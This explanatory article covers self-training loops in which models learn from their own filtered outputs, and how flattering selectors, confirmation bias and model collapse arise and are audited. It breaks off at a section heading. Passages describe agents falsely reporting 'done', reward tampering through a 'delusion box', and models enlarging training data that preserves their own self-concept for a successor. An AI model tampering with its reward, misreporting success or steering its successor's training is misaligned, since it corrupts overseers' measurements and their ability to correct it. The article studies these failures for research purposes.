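# Self-training on flattering data: how models come to learn from experience that favours what they already believe, and how to audit it

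## The self-training loop and what makes a selection flattering

Self-training is a family of methods in which a machine-learning model learns from data it produced itself. The model generates items, a filter keeps some of them, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Engineers applied the idea to simple classifiers as early as the 1960s. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now use it to teach reasoning and programming. If the filter passes the model's habitual mistakes more readily than its other mistakes, every round of training strengthens those habits.

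### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at school mathematics and has 1,000 problems but no answer key. The model writes a solution to each problem. The same model rereads each solution and scores how likely it is to be right. A script keeps the solutions that score above a cut-off and discards the rest. The developer trains the model on the kept solutions as if a teacher had written them, then gives the updated model the next batch of problems.

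Each self-generated item is a *candidate*, the model in training is the *learner*, and the *selector* is whatever determines which candidates the learner trains on, or how much each one counts. Systems usually generate multiple candidates per problem. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) sampled 32 solutions for every problem in a mathematics collection and 64 for every programming task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, covers selectors that check the final answer, take a majority vote over many samples, or use the model itself as judge. It warns that biases may grow when one model both writes and judges.

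A model learns almost nothing from self-training unless a selector chooses which of the examples it has labelled to keep. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training* that a classifier that labels all its unlabelled examples at once and retrains on them performs as it did before. Whatever a round adds must therefore come from the choice of which examples to keep, and much of the harm comes from that choice too.

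The loop takes several forms:

- In pseudo-labelling, a classifier guesses labels for unlabelled examples and trains on the guesses that pass a confidence threshold.
- In self-reward, the model's own judgement, confidence or agreement with itself supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate its own outputs, or those of a copy that has extra information such as the correct answer.
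- A world model, meaning a learned simulator of what follows from an action, produces imagined rollouts (sequences of states, actions and rewards), and an agent trains on these in place of real experience.
- With experience memory, an agent stores episodes or written lessons and reads them again in later tasks, so the loop changes its notes and leaves its weights alone.

Developers accept the risks because trusted labels are scarce. In the classic setting that Amini and colleagues describe, there are a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and labelling the rest is too expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds the newer reason that, once a model performs about as well as its human teachers, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further.

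Self-generated data can also be better training material than a stronger model's output. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for fine-tuning small language models. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, training on the small model's own correct solutions gave a score of 96.9%, and mixing in solutions from GPT-4.1 lowered it to 94.5%. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4.1's solutions dilute the training signal, while the model's own solutions fit the way it already writes. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap is at most four problems. The self-generated solutions used for training were also correct, which a loop without an answer key cannot guarantee.

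### When a selection is flattering

A selection is flattering when, among equally correct candidates, the selector accepts more often (or weights more heavily) those that the learner already favours or that make its results look good. Here, to "favour" or "believe" an answer just means to give it high probability.

Invented numbers for the mathematics example illustrate the definition. Of the 1,000 solutions, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The wrong ones include 200 habitual errors, which the model makes nearly every time it attempts the problem, and 200 slips it would not repeat. The selector accepts 540 right solutions, 120 habitual errors and 20 slips. It is flattering because it accepts 60% of the habitual errors but only 10% of the slips, although both are equally wrong. A second selector that accepts 70 of each kind lets through just as many errors, but it is lenient rather than flattering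 because it does not favour the habitual ones.

Both selectors have a pass rate of 68% against a true accuracy of 60%. Because this judge–truth gap is 8 points for both, flattery and leniency cannot be distinguished by the gap alone. An auditor should make the same comparison for the 60 correct solutions that the selector rejected. If most of them answer problems the model usually gets wrong, the selector has removed the candidates that could have corrected the model.

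The second half of the definition, about results that look good, matters most for agents. Suppose an agent fails two tasks, and one log ends in an error message while the other ends in "done". A selector that keeps the second log as an example of success makes the agent's record look better and teaches it to write "done" even when it has failed.

The definition requires equal correctness because favoured answers are often right, and a selector that accepts them for that reason is working properly. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on tasks with checkable solutions. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges in the set, was correct about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer. But when its own answer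 was wrong, it still picked it in 86% of cases. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom wrong.

Even the 86% does not establish a bias towards the self, since a judge that failed a problem may be unable to recognise anyone's correct solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They recorded the probability that a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a reference answer, then put another model's wrong answer to the same question in its place and subtracted:

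excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Most of the self-preference that earlier studies called narcissism came from difficulty in judging hard questions. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference was 54.1%, which fell to 20 points after subtracting the control, though this result comes from only 20 questions. Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 30.6% to −5.1 points, which means it showed no self-preference.

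That control isolates authorship, which does not vary in the mathematics example because the learner writes every candidate. A selector that accepts any solution containing the learner's usual mistake, whoever wrote it, would show no excess in the test by Roytburg and colleagues but would still be flattering. A self-training loop therefore needs a further control that compares the learner's habitual answers with unusual ones that are equally right or equally wrong, preferably to the same problem.

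Some designs select training data without regard to the model's confidence in it. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), the model proposes code, the environment runs it, and only code that gains the agent usable space goes into the training set. A loop like this can still make results look good on the wrong measure, since gaining space may not be what anyone wanted.

### Three meanings of "prefers to believe"

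One might say that a model trained in a loop with a flattering selector "prefers to believe" its own errors. The phrase could mean a statistical by-product, a learned exploit or a knowing choice, and each requires different evidence.

The by-product requires only that a model reuse its own predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for an image classifier that trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 trusted labels left an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images together with their labels, which tempers overconfident predictions, cut that to 7.16%. With 500 trusted labels, the same remedy left an error of 32.1%. A batch of 100 images then holds about one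 trusted label, and the classifier's own predictions dominate the training signal, so Arazo and colleagues also put a minimum number of labelled images into every batch. This kind of bias is established if errors persist or grow when a learner reuses its predictions and shrink when trusted labels are added, but that result is not evidence about the learner's goals.

Calling the bias an exploit means claiming that training has shaped the learner's policy, its rule for choosing outputs, to raise the score by means other than being right. (The extreme case in theory is the "delusion box", a device an agent uses to rewrite its own observations so that they show success.) The evidence must show that, over the course of training, the score climbs while an independent check of the same outputs stays flat or falls, that the advantage disappears under an unfamiliar scorer, and that a control run without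 that reward shows no such drift. A selector that is biased at the start of training is not enough, because the policy has not yet learned from it. Written reasoning can drift as well. The experiments in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) show reinforcement learning producing motivated reasoning, arguments built to justify a conclusion already settled.

To choose data knowingly, a model needs influence over what goes into training and information about how the data will affect the later model. Its choices must also change when that effect changes and everything else stays the same. Stable preferences among datasets are not enough. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents picked datasets for training other models. The lists from two runs of the same agent had an average overlap of 0.24 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.07 for runs of different agents. Whether the runs were training the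 same base model made no difference. Each agent evidently has habits, but a habitual set of search terms would produce the same numbers.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, which could be the model's weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. They then described to the models a training pool for a successor, made up of six equal groups of demonstrations that each taught one idea of the self. They explained that enlarging a group would make the successor more likely to adopt that idea. The fine-tuned models raised the share of their own idea in 67% to 88% of responses.

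The effect of the choice was therefore easy to see. But the models may have picked the familiar option simply because fine-tuning had just made text about one idea of the self more probable. The results for models that identified with their running process fit this explanation. These models enlarged their own group in 69% of responses, even though no successor can continue a process that has ended. Hao and Ho also asked for single answers to hypothetical questions, so no model selected real data and no successor trained on the result.

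### How far the comparison with human bias goes

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) define confirmation bias in people as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that existing beliefs influence. An experiment by Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), reported in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, produced a version that closely matches the definition of flattering selection. Twenty adults chose repeatedly between two symbols with uncertain payoffs and saw both outcomes each time. Good results changed their estimates more than bad ones for the symbol they chose, while bad results had the larger effect for the symbol they rejected. Another 20 people, who saw only the outcome of their own choice, also learned more from good results. All the outcomes were equally genuine, but people's learning rates, which act as weights on experience, were higher for outcomes that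 supported their choice. Such a bias need not be harmful. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) cites a decade of research suggesting that it can improve an individual's decisions.

*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) argues that when people's expectations bias their perception, they learn more slowly, but their beliefs still converge on the truth. If they also learn less from contrary evidence, their beliefs may never converge. A loop in which the model judges itself has both biases, because the model's beliefs shape both the candidates and their scores.

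In wishful thinking, a desire drives the selection. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, imagines someone who wants to think socialists are violent, searches for news of violent socialists and reads the top 50 stories. This person learns from the stories in the ordinary way and comes to sincerely believe that socialists are violent. The fault lies in the choice of stories, not in the learning, as it does in a self-training loop.

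The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a mechanism in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reward and punishment improve the parts of the brain that choose actions, so someone mauled in lion country should plan fewer trips there. The same training would be disastrous for vision. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system trained on pleasure would learn not to see lions. Alexander suggests that thinking about taxes or politics partly uses circuits that reward can reshape, so people learn not to open their budgeting program. He labels this speculation. The psychologists Lebreton and Palminteri (2023) propose a related idea in *Motivated beliefs may root in biased (reinforcement) learning*.

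In replies collected in Alexander's follow-up post, some readers objected that a proper reinforcement learner would want to see the lion, because being eaten is worse than being frightened. Others thought the difference was the speed of feedback, since a mistake about a lion has consequences within minutes and a mistake about taxes within years. Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the Bitcoin price daily and never sells. A green arrow feels better than a red one, and the investor never faces the consequences of misreading the price. Yet the investor doesn't start to see red arrows as green, so something other than eventual consequences must keep vision accurate.

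When a model's own verdicts supply its reward and the same weights produce those verdicts, training changes the model's ability to judge, and no outside result exposes its errors. Running the code or checking the answer provides that outside result. Freezing the judge stops the reward from changing its verdicts, but the learner can still find outputs that the judge scores wrongly.

Pseudo-labelling entrenches errors without any reward in the system, so the analogy with self-serving belief in people does not extend to desire. The closest human parallel is the trapped prior described in Alexander's essay, such as a fear of dogs so strong that even a calm dog is frightening and each meeting confirms the fear. Alexander notes that an emotionless program could get stuck in the same way, and he treats self-serving belief as a different phenomenon.

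Language models also do not simply reproduce human motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political studies on ten models from five families. The original experiments had nudged people either towards accuracy or towards their party's line, for instance by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation. No model's opinions correlated strongly with the human averages across conditions. The highest correlation in any one study was 0.53, and several were near zero or negative. Because of refusals, only three models answered often enough to be scored on all four studies. The results are evidence against assuming that a model has picked up human wishful thinking from its training text. But the experiment only prompted finished models on political topics and trained none of them, so it does not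 show what a model learns when its own approval is the reward.

Selection is easier to audit in a model's training loop than in Byrnes's reader, who cannot list the stories he never opened. A developer can store every candidate the selector rejected, check the answers afterwards, and compare acceptance rates among solutions that were equally wrong.

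## How a biased filter changes the next model

Suppose a developer has checked every candidate from one round of self-training, including those the selector rejected. Four numbers then describe the round. *Accuracy* is the share of candidates that are correct, and the *pass rate* is the share of candidates the selector accepts. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates it accepts.

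### The arithmetic of one round

Write *a* for accuracy. Correct candidates make up a share *a* of the pool and wrong ones the remaining 1 − *a*, so

pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus the accuracy. Subtracting *a* and regrouping gives

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term measures the wrong answers the selector accepted, and the second measures the correct answers it rejected. The two can cancel, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the selector is accurate. If 40% of answers are correct, a selector with a TPR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.6 has a gap of zero, but 90% of the answers it keeps are wrong.

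The quality of the kept set depends on a ratio. For every a × TPR correct answers the set contains (1 − a) × FPR wrong ones, so

odds that a kept answer is correct = old odds × TPR / FPR

A filter therefore improves the data only if its TPR exceeds its FPR. Take 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct, and two selectors:

| | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.5 | 0.9 |
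| Correct answers kept | 360 | 240 |
| Wrong answers kept | 300 | 540 |
| Total kept | 660 | 780 |
| Share of kept answers that are correct | 54.5% | 30.8% |
| Judge–truth gap | 26 points | 38 points |

The odds start at 2 to 3. Selector A multiplies them by 1.8 and Selector B by two thirds. Selector B makes the data worse but has the higher pass rate, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would prefer it.

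In reinforcement learning the model raises the probability of rewarded answers and lowers the probability of the others, instead of imitating a filtered set. The turning point is the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a common method that scores several answers to one prompt against each other. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplified model gives

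dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)², where J = TPR − FPR

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. J is 0.4 for Selector A and −0.3 for Selector B. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for Python tasks, Qwen-2.5-3B improved when J was above zero and got worse when it was below.

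In this theory, a noisy reward with positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. Experiments with random errors also suggest that noise does little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates independently. The best unit-test score in a run was 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 5% of bad ones, 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the reward carries no information. These are peak scores from a single random seed, which makes the noisy runs look better than they were. The errors were also random, whereas a flattering selector repeats the same errors.

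### How a good average hides bad questions

The formulas hold for any group of answers, even the answers to a single question, and the ratio can differ greatly between groups. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers are about fractions, where the model has a misconception, and only 60 of those are correct. Selector A shares the misconception. It accepts 24 of the 60 correct answers about fractions and 216 of the 240 wrong ones. On other topics it accepts 336 of 340 correct answers and 84 of 360 wrong ones. In total it still accepts 360 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, so the overall TPR and FPR match those in the table. But selection raises the share of correct answers from 49% to 80% on the other topics and lowers it from 20% to 10% on fractions.

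Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a split of this kind in image classification, which they report in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a model with FixMatch, a form of pseudo-labelling, using four trusted labels for each of 100 classes. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes and fell from 15% to zero on others, though the average improved. The model's labels were nearly all right for classes it already did well on, so training on them helped. Its labels for classes it did badly on were mostly wrong, and later rounds did not correct the problem. Their remedy gives the model two output layers. One assigns labels and trains only on trusted examples, while the other learns from the assigned labels and is discarded after training.

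Test suites for code also miss errors more often on some tasks than on others. Each task in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with these tests as the reward, and another with a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the short suite but failed the long one. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the long suite, about 48% had genuine bugs.

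The damage was still small. After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the long suite scored 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks than the copy trained on the short one, and rewarded wrong programs had not become more common. A likely reason is that a short test suite seldom rejects a correct program, so its TPR stays near 1. Even on the task where the suite passes the most wrong programs, the ratio cannot fall far below one, and the reward only stops separating right from wrong. A judge that shares the model's misconception also rejects correct answers, as Selector A did on fractions, and the reward then favours wrong answers. Zhang's result covers small models and short runs. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the effects of systematic false positives, unlike those of random ones, ranged from a low plateau to collapse.

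### Why unfiltered samples should change nothing

Without any filter, a model that trains on its own answers should on average stay as it is. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the argument in one line. Training on a sampled answer *y* moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises log p(y), written ∇log p(y). Averaged over the model's own distribution, that push is

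Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the last holds because probabilities sum to one. For example, a model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% produces a training set with those same proportions, so the model can imitate it without changing.

A biased selector can make the errors it favours more common with each round of training. Suppose a model gives a habitual wrong answer 70% of the time and a correct but unusual one 30% of the time, and the selector accepts 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 60/40. If the model fits the kept data perfectly and the acceptance rates stay constant, the wrong answer's share rises to 78% after one round and 95% after five. Because the bias compounds, even a mild one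 can have a large effect.

The argument describes the average push, but real training sets are finite, so chance also shifts the model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on synthetic data as a random walk, which can wander far even with no preferred direction. Rare answers are hard to recover once lost. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model fitted only to that sample may never produce it again. This narrowing over generations is usually called *model collapse*.

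*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates two known results about repeatedly fitting a bell curve to data and drawing new samples from it. If each generation's curve is fitted only to samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero. If the training set keeps all earlier data, including the original real data, the variance settles on average near its starting value, at about 98% of it with 100 samples per generation.

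A model's answers can wander randomly without a selector, but a steady drift towards favoured answers must have a cause. That cause can be selection, a sampler that leaves out unlikely words, or repeated training on the same sample.

### Five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues separated these two causes in a loop with no selector. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, answer the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its own answers. After each round, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different collection. They ran the main comparisons with three random seeds.

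Sumit and colleagues measured two properties of confidence. *Temperature* is how confident the model is overall, which a developer can correct afterwards by rescaling its scores with a single number. *Discrimination* is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, measured here by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The original model was right 57% of the time with an average confidence of 96%, so almost any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. They therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy first, kept that correction fixed, and measured how far confidence moved away from accuracy afterwards.

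After five rounds, accuracy had barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC had gone from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within noise. But average confidence was 4.9 points above accuracy. Accuracy fell most among the model's most confident answers, from 86.7% to 80.0% in the top fifth. A confidence threshold would pick exactly these answers for the next round, and an accuracy benchmark would not have shown the problem.

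This is *sharpening*: the model's output distribution concentrates on answers it already favoured. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, fell by 60% over four rounds on the answers the model generated. Two ordinary settings were responsible:

- **Repetition.** The loop trained twice on each answer, which pulls the model towards that one sample and away from its full distribution. With a single pass, the model kept 94.4% of its entropy per round, compared with 79.5% in the standard loop. A control that trained twice on half the answers, and so took as many steps as the single pass, kept 88.1%. Less training therefore explains only part of the benefit.
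- **Truncated sampling.** The sampler drew only from the likeliest words that together hold 95% of the probability. Whenever one word alone reached 95%, the sampler had no choice to make. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five, so truncation feeds on itself. Switching it off raised the entropy kept per round to 85.6%.

In a single-seed run with both changes, entropy stayed flat (0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds), as expected from the zero-gradient argument.

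The other remedies mostly improved either temperature or discrimination:

| After five rounds | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | about 0 after rescaling | 86.7% |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +4.9 | 80.0% |
| One pass over each answer | 0.727 | −1.7 | 84.4% |
| Ignoring words the model already gives over 90% | 0.714 | −1.9 | 83.1% |
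| Bonus for higher entropy | 0.715 | 0.0 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss (less weight on confident words) | 0.742 | −13.2 | 90.8% |
| Two untruncated samples per question | 0.742 | −6.9 | 88.3% |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 0.720 | −19.0 | 88.1% |

None of these methods changed accuracy by more than a point. The focal loss and the two-sample version ranked answers better but left the model underconfident. Replacing half the data with trusted answers, a standard defence against collapse, left the model even more underconfident. A developer can correct much of this underconfidence by rescaling each round's model until its average entropy on unlabelled questions matches that of the calibrated starting model. With this correction, the focal loss still ranked answers better than the standard loop (discrimination of 0.750 against 0.699) and had about the same calibration error.

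In one further run, Sumit and colleagues trained the model on the half of each round's answers that it was most confident about, and compared this with training on a random half. Confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy with the confident half and 0.3 points below it with the random half. The model also sharpened faster with the confident half, keeping 83.0% of its entropy per round instead of 88.1%. Accuracy and AUROC were almost the same in both. The comparison used one seed and one selection rule, and Sumit and colleagues call it a warning rather than a result. It is consistent with the mechanism, since a confidence filter selects the answers the model has least left to learn from.

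Sumit and colleagues compared the remedies on one small model. On the larger Qwen3-8B, they repeated only the measurements of temperature and the label-free correction. The training data were short factual answers, and the confidence scores came from the letters of multiple-choice options. Unlike many practical loops, this one did not also check answers for correctness.

### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

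Researchers in image classification called this feedback confirmation bias or noise accumulation well before language models trained on their own text. Arazo and colleagues noted in 2019 that a network confident in its own wrong labels tends to resist change. Their simplest illustration uses 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with four trusted labels in each. Plain pseudo-labelling produces a straight boundary that cuts through both crescents. Blending pairs of examples bends the boundary towards the true shape, and including trusted examples in every batch improves it further.

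The reason trusted labels lose their influence is visible in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = (number of labelled examples × their average loss) + (number of unlabelled examples × their average loss)

With few labelled examples the second term dominates, and showing those examples more often restores some weight to the first.

The form of the label also matters. A *hard* label treats a 70% prediction as certain, so training on it pushes the model to become more confident. A *soft* label keeps the 70%, so it produces no gradient if the model still predicts 70%, as in the zero-gradient argument. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels, but their basic method also included a term that concentrates each prediction on one class, so some of the sharpening was deliberate.

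Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, worked out when hard and soft labels are useful for a simple classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. With few rounds, the best strategy is to select confident examples, use fairly hard labels and make large updates. With many rounds, soft labels and small updates do better, because the classifier can extract information from the data almost without adding noise. In both cases, self-training performs nearly as well as training on true labels if the two classes are about equally common. If one class is much rarer, ordinary self-training does much worse, but two changes bring it nearly level again: moving from soft to hard labels over the rounds, and freezing the term that sets the classifier's overall lean towards one class. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is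 not fully rigorous, though Takahashi checked its predictions against simulations.

### What a perfect filter cannot add

If a filter's false positive rate is zero, every answer it keeps is correct. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested how much a model can improve with such a filter and no stronger model to learn from. Qwen3-4B was given two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and wrote a small program to reproduce it. An exact interpreter ran each program on further examples, and only programs that passed went into the next round's training set.

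Self-training raised the share of easier tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the next. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. But when Strozzi allowed 64 attempts per task, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four independent training runs. Training had made the model better at producing solutions it could already find, but less likely to find rare ones.

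The equation from Rad and colleagues has the same limit. If the probability of a correct answer is zero, *p* equals 1, the right-hand side is zero and nothing changes. Their theory also predicts that, among several correct ways to answer, the one that starts out most likely eventually displaces the others. The limit may not hold for every kind of training. Strozzi cites work by Liu and colleagues in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning, varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model solved problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Strozzi's loop ran for a few rounds and included no incentive to explore.

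A perfect filter can also favour what the model already knows, by keeping mostly questions the model finds easy. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed this in linear regression. A fitted line generates answers with some random noise, and an exact checker accepts those within a set distance of the truth. Each answer's error is the line's own error plus the noise. If the noise is small, most accepted answers come from places where the line was already nearly right, so refitting to them corrects little. With more noise, some answers land near the truth even where the line is wrong, and refitting to those can correct it, but too much noise is also harmful.

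A stricter checker does not always produce a better model. When training updates only some of the parameters, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the error falls at first as the checker tightens, then rises because too few examples survive. By contrast, *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that perfectly verified synthetic data worked as well as clean data in a simple classification problem. The synthetic data in that problem still held all the information needed, and the checker only had to extract it.

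### Does filtering prevent collapse or cause it?

Several results favour filtering. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse, even with no real data, by using its own confidence to filter its outputs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an outside verifier, a person or a better model, who adds information that the training loop lacks.

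*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) had Qwen3 models check their own solutions in three stages and keep only those that passed every repeated check. Training on the kept solutions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 16.7 points on recent mathematics competitions and 8.3 on coding. Training on unfiltered coding solutions made the model worse. Strict checks worked best with many candidate solutions per question, because with few they left too little to train on.

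Curation by people has its own favourable theorem. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who see K outputs and tend to pick the one they like best. If r(x) is how much they like output x, and K is large, one round of retraining gives

new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

This multiplies the odds as before, but with e^r in place of the acceptance rate. Repeating it enough times drives the expected reward to its maximum and the reward's variance to zero.

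Qiao and colleagues start from similar mathematics and call the outcome a failure. Their example is a hospital that is not allowed to share patient data and judges synthetic records by their resemblance to its own patients. They prove that repeatedly selecting the records closest to a fixed target moves the average to that target and shrinks the variance to zero, even when the training set keeps all earlier data, which would prevent collapse without the selection. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. The proofs assume bell-curve data, a score with a single peak, and a starting point near that peak.

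The two theorems are compatible. Ferbach and colleagues' model ends up with all the outputs that share the top score, in their original proportions. It therefore keeps every correct answer if they all share the top score, but only one kind of output if the score has a single peak, as in the hospital example. Losing the other outputs counts as collapse if anyone wanted them, and as alignment otherwise. A judge's scores have a single peak if it gives slightly higher marks to the model's usual phrasing or method, even if it never accepts a wrong answer.

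A filter can change the mix of categories even when its score doesn't explicitly depend on category. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small pictures per round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the label. The proportions of the ten classes became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

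The theorem of Fu and colleagues and the single-seed test on Qwen3-1.7B conflict because they use different set-ups and measures of success. According to Sumit and colleagues, in the theorem the original model is frozen and scores several candidates for each prompt. In their own test, the current model's confidence decided what to keep, and each question had only one answer, so the filter chose between questions as well as between answers. The theorem is about collapse, while the test measured overconfidence, which a model can develop without collapsing. Sumit and colleagues also qualify the result on outside verifiers, saying that the early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

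Adding real data helps, but the theoretical guarantee requires a fairly large share of it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs a user chooses from. With four pictures to choose from, that means under a quarter. In the experiment with ten classes, a training set that was two thirds real kept the classes roughly equal. But Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that a limited share of real data did not protect a model when someone curated the synthetic part maliciously.

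All these results concern a model that learns from its own outputs alone. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs, such as one that captions images and one that draws them. If people curate the captions, the captioning model changes, the drawing model trains on the new captions, and its pictures go back into the captioning model's training data. This feedback can reduce the benefit of curation or make curation harmful. The proofs require well-behaved loss functions and enough real data for the two models to stabilise, but experiments that relaxed these conditions showed the same pattern.

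Users can also act as a filter by leaving. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated a service that collects fewer questions from groups it serves badly. Over repeated retraining, this feedback increased what they call preference bias and decreased what they call disparate bias.

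## Models that grade their own answers

A developer without an answer key can have the model grade its own answers and then train on those grades. The grades are then used both to measure the answers and to shape the next model, and training on them can make them unreliable as measurements. Theorists began with the extreme case, in which the learner completely controls its own score.

### The delusion box

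Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent with unlimited computing power. A device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the world. Each action consists of a move in the world and a program for the box. The program can pass the world's signals to the agent unchanged or replace them with signals the agent chooses.

A reinforcement-learning agent finds its reward, a number between 0 and 1, among those signals, so it can program the box to report a 1 at every step. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

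P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the honest reward averages 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and exploration can push P above it. Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it rigorously.

An agent that maximises correct predictions also uses the box, to give itself observations it can predict. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes uses it too. But an agent that values ruling out hypotheses about the world has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself.

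Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent should compute utility from its learned model of the world instead of from its observations. For example, when he cannot see or hear his dogs, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs themselves rather than what he observes. An agent built this way gains nothing by falsifying its observations. But its designers must specify what it should care about before they know what its model will look like. Hibbard also supports the idea with two worked examples, not a general proof.

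Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about which states are good. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward. In their example, a chess agent could rig its sensor to report a win. To prevent this, they allow an action only if the rewards the agent predicts after it match those implied by its beliefs about which positions are good. Rigging the sensor breaks this rule because the agent would then be certain of a reward of 1, while its beliefs about chess left it unsure of the position's value. Their analysis covers only a single action and a single reward, and they leave open how to construct suitable beliefs reliably.

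### A grade that is also the reward

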